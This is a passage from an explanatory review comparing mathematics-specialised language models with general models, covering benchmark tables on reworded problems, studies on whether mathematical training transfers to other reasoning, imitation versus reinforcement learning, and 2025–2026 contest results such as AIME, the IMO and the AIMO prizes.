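| Qwen2.5-7B | general base model | 5.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | specialised base model | 10.8% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 44.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, trained further | 18.8% | 7.5% | 5.8% | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| DeepMath-Zero-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained further | 30.4% | 18.8% | 9.2% | 77.4% | 63.8% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained further | 72.9% | 52.1% | 30.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
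| Qwen3-8B | newer general model | 73.8% | 61.5% | 42.9% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

The two DeepMath models are the closest to a controlled comparison, because both went through DeepMath's further training in mathematics and differ mainly in their starting point. The one that started from Qwen2.5-Math, a specialised model, leads by 3.2 points on the MATH-500 originals and 4.2 on the stories. On AIME 2024 it leads by about 11 points on both the originals and the stories, but by only 3.4 with hidden conditions, where both models solve very few problems. Starting from a specialised model therefore helped as much on the stories as on the originals.

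Among the base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite far more of MATH-500 than its parent. If it relied heavily on recognising the text, its score should have fallen more than its parent's when the problems were retold, but it fell 8.1 points and its parent's fell 13.5. This is only a hint that recall doesn't explain most of what Qwen2.5-Math can do, because both scores are low enough to suggest that the prompt didn't suit base models.

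OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, a much stronger descendant of Qwen2.5-Math, compares less well with a general model. It ties with Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2024 originals but trails it by 9.4 points on the stories and by 12.9 with hidden conditions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.4 points is about three problems. Qwen3-8B's lead also grows on the AIME 2025 and MATH-500 stories, though by only two or three points. Similarly, on the altered grade-school problems, a specialised model did worse than a general one that had matched it on the originals.

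Cao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that specialised training beyond a first round of fine-tuning doesn't improve results on the rewritten problems. One of their two examples doesn't fit this conclusion, according to their own table. AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia made by further training a descendant of Qwen2.5-Math, gained 20.4 points over its starting model on the AIME 2024 originals, 8.8 on the stories and 9.6 on the problems with hidden conditions. Nearly half of the improvement carried over, although the share of accuracy lost between original and story grew from 18% to 30%. Their other example, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, fits the conclusion. It gained a point on the originals and lost 6.5 on the stories.

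### Stating the problem without solving it

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors that three strong general models made on problems rewritten as stories, whose original versions they had solved. About 80% were formulation errors, in which the model translated the story into the wrong mathematics before calculating anything. For example, DeepSeek-R1 missed that a gear making at most six rotations a minute needs at least 10 seconds for each rotation.

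They also tested formulation separately by asking models to write out the underlying problem without the story. An automatic judge compared the result with the original. Like the listing task in *PyraMathBench*, this requires a model to extract information without going on to solve the problem. The table compares Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output with Qwen3 models of about the same size.

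| Size of the R1-trained model | Its parent | Correct formulations | Qwen3 of similar size | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 48.1% | 62.0% | 13.9 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 57.1% | 73.8% | 16.7 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 65.3% | 72.4% | 7.1 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |

The two models with a specialised parent trail Qwen3 by 14 and 17 points, and the two with a general parent trail it by 7 and 5. This pattern is consistent with mathematical training making a model worse at restating a problem. But the models with specialised parents are also the smallest, and whatever the older generation lacked may affect small models more. Cao and colleagues didn't test a specialised and a general parent at the same size.

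Their training experiment shows more directly what happens when a general model gets mathematical training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's base model on 50,000 abstract problems, and a separate copy on the same problems retold as stories. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was:

| Fine-tuning | Original | Story | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| 50,000 abstract problems | 44.4% | 35.4% | 20.0% |
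| The same problems as stories | 47.7% | 44.8% | 30.6% |

Training on abstract problems raised accuracy by 31 points on the originals, 28 on the stories and 17 on the hardest form, which has hidden conditions. Most of the gain therefore carried over to the stories, and about half to the hardest form. Some of the gain may come from learning to reason at length, since DeepSeek-R1 generated the training solutions. Training on stories added another 9 points on the stories and 11 on the problems with hidden conditions, and did not lower accuracy on the originals.

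Qwen3-8B solved 53.9% of the rewritten problems when it worked on them directly, but only 20.8% when a copy fine-tuned to turn stories into abstract problems restated them first. When a copy without that fine-tuning restated them, the figure was 48.9%, so the extra step lowered the score somewhat and the fine-tuning lowered it much more.

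## Whether mathematical training improves other kinds of reasoning

Mathematics is a convenient subject for training because programs can check the answers and developers can generate millions of problems. If the skill carried over to science, programming or logic, mathematical training would be an easy way to improve a model generally. Results vary by training stage. Continued pretraining on mathematics helped a model that was weak outside programming. Training models to imitate short solutions usually lowered their scores on other tasks by a point or two. Training on long solutions or with reinforcement learning brought large gains in some studies but not in others.

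### Continued pretraining

Shao and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath's base model on general exams and on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Test | Parent (DeepSeek-Coder) | DeepSeekMath, base | Mistral 7B (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.1% | 54.9% | 62.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 55.2% | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| HumanEval | 43.2% | 40.9% | 28.0% |
| MBPP | 60.4% | 52.6% | 41.4% |

DeepSeekMath scored 5.8 points higher on MMLU and 4.3 higher on BIG-Bench Hard than its parent, a programming model, and Shao and colleagues conclude that mathematical training helps language understanding and reasoning in general. But DeepSeekMath's training mix also included 50 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and the mathematical pages contain plenty of English prose. Training on either would probably help a programming model on MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and history. DeepSeekMath still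 trails Mistral 7B on MMLU by 7.5 points. The BIG-Bench Hard gain is harder to explain this way, since DeepSeekMath beats Mistral there. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, it scores 7.8 points below its finished parent and the same as the unfinished copy from which its training started.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, repeated the comparison under conditions closer to those of a finished product. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath, its parent, Rho-Math-7B and Mistral 7B on the same 200,000 or so general conversations. Rho-Math-7B is Mistral 7B with continued pretraining on mathematics. They also fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B on these conversations mixed with an equal number of mathematics problems, one with solutions in words and the other with solutions written as programs. The table gives the difference in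 points between each mathematics-trained model and the matching model without that training.

| Test | DeepSeekMath (continued pretraining) | Rho-Math (continued pretraining) | Fine-tuning, solutions in words | Fine-tuning, solutions as programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| LogiQA (logical reading questions) | +1.0 | +0.2 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
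| ProofWriter (deduction from stated rules) | −2.6 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.1 | −4.7 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-STEM | +6.8 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −1.0 | −4.8 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +6.0 | −4.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +3.8 | +1.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Average | +2.1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

Zhou and colleagues write that DeepSeekMath improved on six of the eight tests, while one kind of fine-tuning lowered scores on seven and the other on all eight. But in the results they report, each kind lowered scores on only six tests, and many of the declines are small. They conclude that continued pretraining generalises somewhat and that fine-tuning on short solutions doesn't.

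Rho-Math's results count against the conclusion that pretraining on mathematics improves general reasoning more than fine-tuning does. Rho-Math is the fairer comparison because it started from Mistral 7B, as the two fine-tuned models did, and it did no better than they did. Zhou and colleagues explain the advantage of pretraining by coverage. When they mapped training texts and test questions by similarity, the web pages of OpenWebMath overlapped with the general tests much more than MetaMath's word problems did. But Rho-Math was also trained on OpenWebMath. The difference in starting models seems a better explanation. After training on the conversations alone, DeepSeek-Coder scored 40.1% on ARC-Challenge and Mistral scored 54.1%. DeepSeekMath, which was built on DeepSeek-Coder, gained six points to reach 46.1%, so it was catching up on things that Mistral had already learned.

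### Short and long solutions

The solutions in those fine-tuning sets are brief. Since late 2024 developers have also trained on long ones, in which a model checks its steps, backs up and tries another route. Zhou and colleagues tested two models trained this way, LIMO and s1.1, both fine-tuned from the general model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. LIMO was trained on 817 mathematics problems, and s1.1 on 1,000 problems, mostly mathematical, with a few on law, logic and English. As a control, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 solutions to about 419 tokens each and trained another copy of the Qwen model on them.

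| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1 with short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 65.4% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 50.0% | 55.1% | 60.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 80.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 26.4% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 21.1% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's input or output) | 69.3% | 77.5% | 65.9% | 52.1% |
| HumanEval | 87.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% |

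LIMO scored higher than its starting model on every test, by up to 18 points. It probably learned little logic from 817 mathematics problems, but its answers became much longer, growing from 414 tokens to 2,303 on LogiQA. On HumanEval, its answers grew only from 173 tokens to 228, and it solved just two more of the 164 problems. When the starting model was trained on the same questions with short solutions, five of its six scores fell.

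The long style of reasoning was probably what helped, and mathematics was a convenient source of it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test long solutions to problems from another field, which would settle the question. They did fine-tune Mistral 7B on short examples of code, general reasoning and mixed knowledge, and none of these brought broad gains either, so the weak transfer from short solutions is not specific to mathematics.

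In *MathAgent*, Yu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct write new solutions to five sets of about 1,000 problems, including LIMO's, and fine-tuned the general model Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Scores fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard (1.9 with LIMO's questions) and by 0.2 to 1.1 points on MMLU. HumanEval scores rose for three of the five sets, by at most 3.6 points, or six problems. The model and the tests differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, but here too the questions alone didn't produce general gains.

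### Imitation and reinforcement on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether imitation (supervised fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning carries over better. They tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, on four mathematics tests, four "other reasoning" tests and four "non-reasoning" tests. For each group g of tests they averaged the relative gain over the untuned model,

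ΔR_g = average over the tests in g of ( tuned score − base score ) / base score

and divided the result by the gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

A transferability index of 50 means that the relative gain outside mathematics was half as large as the gain in mathematics, and a negative index means that scores outside mathematics fell. Models trained with reinforcement learning had higher indices than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, across model sizes and families. Many of the fine-tuned models had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests.

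Those models also differed in their training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled test on Qwen3-14B-Base with 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two copies to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one using solutions generated with Qwen3-32B's long thinking mode on and the other using solutions generated with it off. They trained a third copy with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers.

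| Test | Base | Imitation, long thinking | Imitation, no long thinking | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
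| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

The reinforcement copy improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. Each imitation copy got worse on six of them.

The index is a poor summary of these scores. On the other reasoning tests, Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for reinforcement, 68.6 for imitation with long thinking and 741.5 for imitation without it. The last copy has the highest index, although it is not the best, because the index divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which was only about 18% for that copy. ACPBench distorts the index further, since a rise from 10.7% to 69.3% is a relative gain of 548% and outweighs the other three tests. All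 three copies made that jump, so much of it may come from the base model learning to answer in the expected form.

Applying the formula to the published scores doesn't quite reproduce the published values either. It gives 84 for reinforcement and 86 for imitation with long thinking, which is effectively a tie. Without ACPBench, the figures are 15 and about −1, and reinforcement is ahead again. The index for the non-reasoning tests is more reliable, at +29.3 for reinforcement and −41.2 for imitation with long thinking, and it agrees with the individual scores.

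Some of the losses are suspiciously large. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a score of 2.3% is far worse than guessing. The imitation copies may have reasoned at length without giving an answer that the marking program could read. That would still be a defect for users, but a different one from forgetting facts.

### Why imitation changes a model more

Huan and colleagues base their explanation on the source of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in another model's solution, including tokens the model being trained would almost never have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own solutions, so their tokens were already likely and training only shifts probability among them. Supervised fine-tuning should therefore disturb the model more, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

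The researchers measured how much training disturbed the model in three ways. For its internal activity, they recorded each layer's response to the same inputs before and after training and reduced the responses to their two main directions of variation. They then averaged the resulting positions over all layers and measured the distance between the averages before and after training. The last row of the table shows the average scores on the non-reasoning tests.

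| | Imitation, long thinking | Imitation, no long thinking | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on mathematics | 19.2 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| Shift on other reasoning | 6.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Shift on non-reasoning tasks | 38.2 | 113.7 | 36.9 |
| Average non-reasoning score (base: 45.7%) | 21.1% | 29.0% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement shifted the model least in every row. But the account requires the size of the shift to predict the damage, and it doesn't. On the non-reasoning tasks, reinforcement and imitation with long thinking produced nearly the same shift, 36.9 and 38.2, but their scores differed by 32 points. Imitation without long thinking shifted the model three times as far as imitation with it, yet did less harm.

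The evidence from the models' output fits better. Huan and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed, to compare the probabilities that the models assign to the next token before and after training. On IFEval it was 0.283 after imitation without long thinking and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. They also checked how the base model would have ranked each token that a tuned model wrote. The average difference in rank was 10.6 places after imitation and 0.98 after reinforcement learning.

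One example was a request for a resignation email with its title in double angular brackets. The reinforcement copy chose 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, and the copy that imitated long thinking chose 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in long mathematical solutions but don't help in writing an email. Huan and colleagues suggest that this overthinking lowers scores on simple tasks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by removing those words from the training solutions.

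### A specialised model beside its parent

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its general parent were both trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One version of the specialised model was first trained by imitation learning, and the name of the parent's trained version suggests that it was too.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | MATH | GPQA | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
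|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, base | 53.5% | 44.4% | 26.6% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| – after reinforcement | 81.5% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| – after imitation, then reinforcement | 85.1% | 65.2% | 45.3% | 79.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (parent), base | 61.8% | 39.4% | 40.9% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| – after reinforcement | 78.7% | 51.0% | 41.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

The specialised base model trails its parent by 14 to 21 points on LogiQA, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning then raised its scores on all three, which Zhou and colleagues present as generalisation. Much of the gain looks like recovery, since the best specialised version only returns to the parent's starting score on ARC-Challenge. The parent's own scores hardly changed on these three tests. But both models gained on GPQA, where the best specialised version leads the parent by 14 points.

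The measured gaps between the two base models probably overstate the real difference. The parent scored 62.9% on GSM8K in this set-up, against the 85.4% that Qwen reports with worked examples in the prompt, so the conditions didn't suit base models. The most worrying result is in programming, where imitation training before reinforcement learning lowered the specialised model's HumanEval score to 50.6%, 29 points below the parent's.

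### Gains that stay within mathematics

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues found much less transfer from reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train general Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each run three times. The models improved on mathematics tests outside the training set, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and two competitions. Scores on HumanEval and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, stayed almost flat at every size. On zebra puzzles (logic-grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic), the larger models got worse as training went on, most clearly at 14 billion parameters.

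Tan and colleagues suspect that intensive training on mathematics damages other reasoning abilities. Another possible explanation for the puzzle results is the answer format, because the prompt asks for a structured table inside special markers, while the mathematical training rewards a single answer in a box. The non-mathematical tests are also small, with 164 to 200 questions each. At a score of 50% on 200 questions, the 95% interval is about seven points either way, so a gain of a few points at any one size could go unnoticed. But the curves are flat across seven sizes, which is stronger evidence than any single size gives and rules out gains like LIMO's.

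Imitation on a much larger scale had a far more drastic effect. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of long solutions, either all mathematics or all competitive programming. Each model did well in its own field but failed almost completely in the other. At seven billion parameters, the mathematics model scored 93.6% on MATH-500 and the programming model scored 58.7% on LiveCodeBench. No mathematics model of any size solved more than 0.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and no programming model solved more than 0.1% of MATH-500.

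A programming model that strong can surely still add. The cross-field scores depend on strict marking, which accepts only a boxed answer in mathematics and only code between the right markers in programming. Before any fine-tuning, the 7B base model scored 4.2% on MATH-500 under the strict rules and 61.8% when the marking program looked for the answer anywhere in the output. Hassid and colleagues give no lenient scores for the cross-field tests, where the models probably wrote a program or a boxed number regardless of the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math did something similar on the mathematical subtasks, calculating when it was told only to make a list.

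The same experiment gives another reason not to infer general ability from a mathematics score. Hassid and colleagues also trained a 7B model from random starting weights on the mathematical solutions alone, and it reached 79.5% on MATH-500.

### Training on counterexamples

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) looked at a narrower kind of transfer, from one mathematical skill to others, in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a general model, to disprove false statements, which they made by deleting one condition from an undergraduate theorem. For example, a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval is bounded. Without "closed" this is false, because 1/x is continuous but unbounded on the interval from 0 to 1, excluding 0. For each statement, a Python program checks that the model's example meets the remaining conditions and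 makes the conclusion false.

The model first imitated 1,000 examples and was then trained with GRPO on about 3,500 statements. None of the training problems came from the tests in the table. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| College mathematics in MMLU | 34% | 54% | 72% |
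| Recognising true theorems as true | 27% | 0% | 66% |

Zouak and colleagues regard GSM8K as the cleanest result because the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly there, so the gain of five points, about 66 problems, should reflect better reasoning. The gain came entirely from reinforcement learning. The jump on MATH-500 comes mostly from better answer formatting, as they partly acknowledge. Yu, Rao and colleagues measured 72.4% for the base version of the same model, more than the 65% it reaches here after all the training. The untrained model also reached the length limit mid-reasoning on 62% of the true theorems. If that happened on GSM8K as well, some of the five points may come from shorter answers that fit within the limit.

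The last row shows most clearly how imitation can narrow a model. Every statement in the training set was false, and after imitation the model treated every true theorem as false too, in all four runs. Reinforcement also used only false statements, but it repaired the damage because of how it rewarded answers. The model may write "NONE" if it finds no counterexample. Under the simpler of two rewards, a successful counterexample earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0, the same as giving up, so the model gains nothing by bluffing. The other reward gives partial credit. An example that meets all the conditions but fails to break the conclusion earns 0.35 (0.25 for the conditions and 0.10 for its form), while giving up loses 0.20. The model trained with this reward disproved false statements equally well but recognised only 33% of the true theorems.

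This is good evidence that the design of the reward matters, and weaker evidence that reinforcement generally works better than imitation. Reinforcement always started from the imitation copy, so Zouak and colleagues never tested it alone. All the tests are mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps with science or code.

### Where the studies disagree

Three of the studies ran reinforcement learning on mathematics with general models, and they report different effects elsewhere. The table gives changes in points.

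| Study and starting model | Programming | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B base | +10.9 (LiveCodeBench) | +15.1 (GPQA) | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B base | +0.5 (HumanEval) | +11.6 (GPQA) | +0.5 (LogiQA) |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B base | +11.6 (HumanEval) | 0.0 (GPQA) | +9.1 (LogiQA) |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B | flat (HumanEval) | flat (SuperGPQA) | worse at large sizes (zebra puzzles) |

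Model size doesn't explain the differences. Tan and colleagues tested the same model family at 7B and 32B and saw no clear gain on HumanEval at either size. Zhou and colleagues, however, found a gain of 11.6 points at 32B, or 19 problems, which is too large to be chance.

The choice of test accounts for part of the disagreement on science and logic. GPQA's questions cover physics, chemistry and biology, and many need a calculation, so mathematical training should help more there than across SuperGPQA's 285 disciplines. LogiQA is multiple choice, while zebra puzzles require a completed grid. But both studies use HumanEval, and the most likely cause of their disagreement there is the starting score. Zhou and colleagues' 32B base model began at 79.8%, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version scores 87.2% without extra mathematical training. More than seven points of the 11.6-point gain could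 therefore come from learning to answer requests properly. The same doubt applies to Huan and colleagues' gains, which also start from a base model.

The results of the imitation studies differ even more, from LIMO's gains on every test to the near-zero scores reported by Hassid and colleagues. Results were worse in the studies that used more training data. LIMO's developers used 817 examples, Huan and colleagues 47,000 problems, and Hassid and colleagues about 100 billion tokens. LIMO also started from a model that could already follow instructions, while the other two studies started from base models. Both differences would favour LIMO. None of these studies varied the number of examples while holding the starting model and the style of solution fixed, so the effect of amount alone is still unmeasured.

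## Specialised models beside general reasoning models in 2026

When DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math came out in 2024, a long stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics was still mostly limited to specialised models. Developers have since added that stage to their general models, with mathematics as one subject among several. On problems with a single final answer, a specialised model now has little or no advantage over a general model of the same size and age. On long proofs, it can still outperform the general model it was built from, but only slightly and with a lot of computing.

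### How the training moved into general models

Programming and parts of science, like mathematics, have problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained its general reasoning model R1 on all these kinds of problems using GRPO, the method it had introduced with DeepSeekMath. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding correct final answers improved language models' results on contests such as AIME from poor to near-perfect within a year.

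Alibaba's Qwen team used Qwen2.5-Math to write mathematical text for training Qwen3, the general series that followed in 2025. The Qwen models near the top of the 2026 contest tables come from the general series. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, data and techniques from a mathematics model that won a contest in 2025 also went into Llama Nemotron Ultra, a general model.

### DeepSeek's second mathematics model

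DeepSeek did build another specialised model, DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025. Its parent this time is a general model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base. Shao, Luo and colleagues wanted a model that writes proofs, and a reward for final answers is no use there, since many proofs have no final answer to check. They also found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and passed obviously faulty ones as correct. The new training has three parts:

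1. A verifier learns to criticise a proof and give it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earns more the closer its score is to theirs.
2. A verifier could guess the right score and invent the errors. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore checks whether the errors it names exist.
3. The generator writes a proof and then an assessment of its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment.

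Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. If the generator also gave itself 0.5, with sound reasons, its total is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If it gave itself 1, the self-assessment scores only 0.5 and the total falls to 0.50. The generator therefore scores higher by admitting a gap than by presenting the proof as complete, and highest by repairing the gap.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the top human score was 90. Both contests took place before the model's release, so their problems may have been in its training data. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but the answers were graded by the final version of the verifier that had rewarded it in training. None of these results compares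 the model with the one it was built from.

### A proof specialist beside its parent

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, compares two specialised models with the general model they were trained from, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. One was trained to imitate 414,890 examples, about 70% of which show how to judge a proof, or a judgement of a proof, rather than how to write a proof. The general model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the proofs. The other was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra solved in one to three of four attempts.

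The test had 30 problems, 20 of them newly written and unpublished. Each model made 128 attempts at each problem, judged every attempt up to 64 times, and rewrote the best ones over at most eight rounds. The search stopped once a proof had at least 60 valid judgements, all with full marks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then marked the proofs out of 7, for a maximum of 210 points.

| Points scored | General parent | After imitation | After reinforcement |
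|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 |
| After round 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 |
| After round 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 |
| Counting the best proof where the model accepted none | 162 | 165 | 180 |

The specialised versions gained points earlier than their parent. The imitation version had twice the parent's points after one round, but was only two points ahead after eight. The reinforcement version finished 18 points ahead, which is less than the points for three problems.

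Part of the early lead came from longer answers. In a related run with 128 attempts at each problem, the parent generated about 0.3 billion tokens, the reinforcement version 0.76 billion and the imitation version 1.6 billion. The choice of problems also put the parent at a disadvantage. Moshkov and colleagues estimated difficulty from a trial run of the parent, and a third of the test consists of problems it failed in that run. They did not select problems based on the specialised versions' failures.

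The specialised versions are much stricter judges of proofs than their parent, but not much better at telling right proofs from wrong ones. On 300 proofs, the parent accepted 31.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 22.8% of the right ones, while the imitation version accepted 4.5% and rejected 69.1%. When Moshkov and colleagues combined the votes of the two specialised versions and accepted a proof on 12 of 16, the corresponding error rates were 25.4% and 30.9%, not far from the parent's. Strictness still suits a long search, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search and rejecting a right one only delays it.

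### AIME and the IMO in 2026

A model cannot have memorised problems from a contest held after its release, but contests with short numerical answers are becoming less useful because the scores are too high. Vals AI's *AIME* page shows that the independent tester retired the contest as a benchmark in April 2026, when the top score was 98.13%.

Smaller models still get different scores on AIME 2026, which took place in February. The table combines figures from Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2026*, Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME 26* and LLM Stats' *AIME 2026*. These sites gather scores from different publications, so the test conditions vary.

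| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | far larger than the others | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 91.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 30 billion | 90.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 billion | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 80.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | about 4 billion | 50.3% |

Nemotron-Cascade-2, which NVIDIA trained intensively on hard reasoning and proofs, is the closest to a specialised model in the table. On AIME, it scored one point higher than NVIDIA's general model of the same size and about the same as the general Qwen3.5. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the three are tied.

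Most of these models came out after February 2026, so their training data could have included the problems. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Thinking in August 2025, too early for its training data to include them. This general model with four billion parameters scored about 80%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a larger specialised model from 2024, scored 10.6% on the previous year's AIME. The two contests had different problems, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

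At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants write full proofs, which people mark. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model won gold with proofs written in ordinary prose. At the 2026 contest, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI model to get a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

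NVIDIA's system, which combined Nemotron 3 Ultra with its two specialised versions, scored 30 out of 42 in the same contest, one point above the gold cutoff. Official IMO graders marked its answers. The run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $4,800 even at a dollar an hour. Cline, which makes a coding tool, later gave the six problems to eight general models. DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored 30, at a cost of 12 cents.

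The two scores of 30 aren't equivalent, because official graders marked NVIDIA's entry while Cline arranged its own marking. NVIDIA's internal judges and its outside jury of three models both gave its entry about 32, two points more than the official graders did. If Cline's marking was too generous by the same amount, V4 Flash would fall just short of gold. Still, a general model seems to have come close to the specialised system using a tiny fraction of the computing.

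### What the Progress Prize entrants built on

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prizes are contests in which open models solve new problems on limited hardware. In the third, each entry had five hours on a single GPU to solve 50 problems with whole-number answers. These limits ought to favour small specialised models.

| Contest | Entry | Score out of 50 | Parent | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
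| AIMO 1 (2024) | Numina, winner | 29 | DeepSeekMath 7B base (specialised) | Over 800,000 problems with solutions |
| AIMO 2 (2025) | NVIDIA, winner | 34 | Qwen2.5-14B base (general) | 540,000 problems with millions of written solutions |
| AIMO 3 (2026) | Nitarach, an entrant | 39.3 on average | gpt-oss-120b (general) | None |

Winning teams in the AI Mathematical Olympiad moved from a mathematics-specialised starting model to a general one, though scores can't be compared across contests because the problems differ. PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024) announced the first winner, whose entry was built on DeepSeekMath's base model, according to its model card on Hugging Face. A mailing-list post, *The recent AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle*, describes how Numina fine-tuned the model in two steps, first to write solutions in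 words and then to turn them into Python code. NVIDIA's winning team started from a general model, trained it much harder, and also trained it to compare its own candidate solutions and pick one.

An untuned general model did well in the third contest. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, eight times per problem and took a weighted majority vote. Over 21 identical entries, it scored between 34 and 42 and averaged 39.3, while the top score on the leaderboard was 46. Nitarach also tried 23 variations in prompts, sampling and models, but none reliably improved the score. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts.

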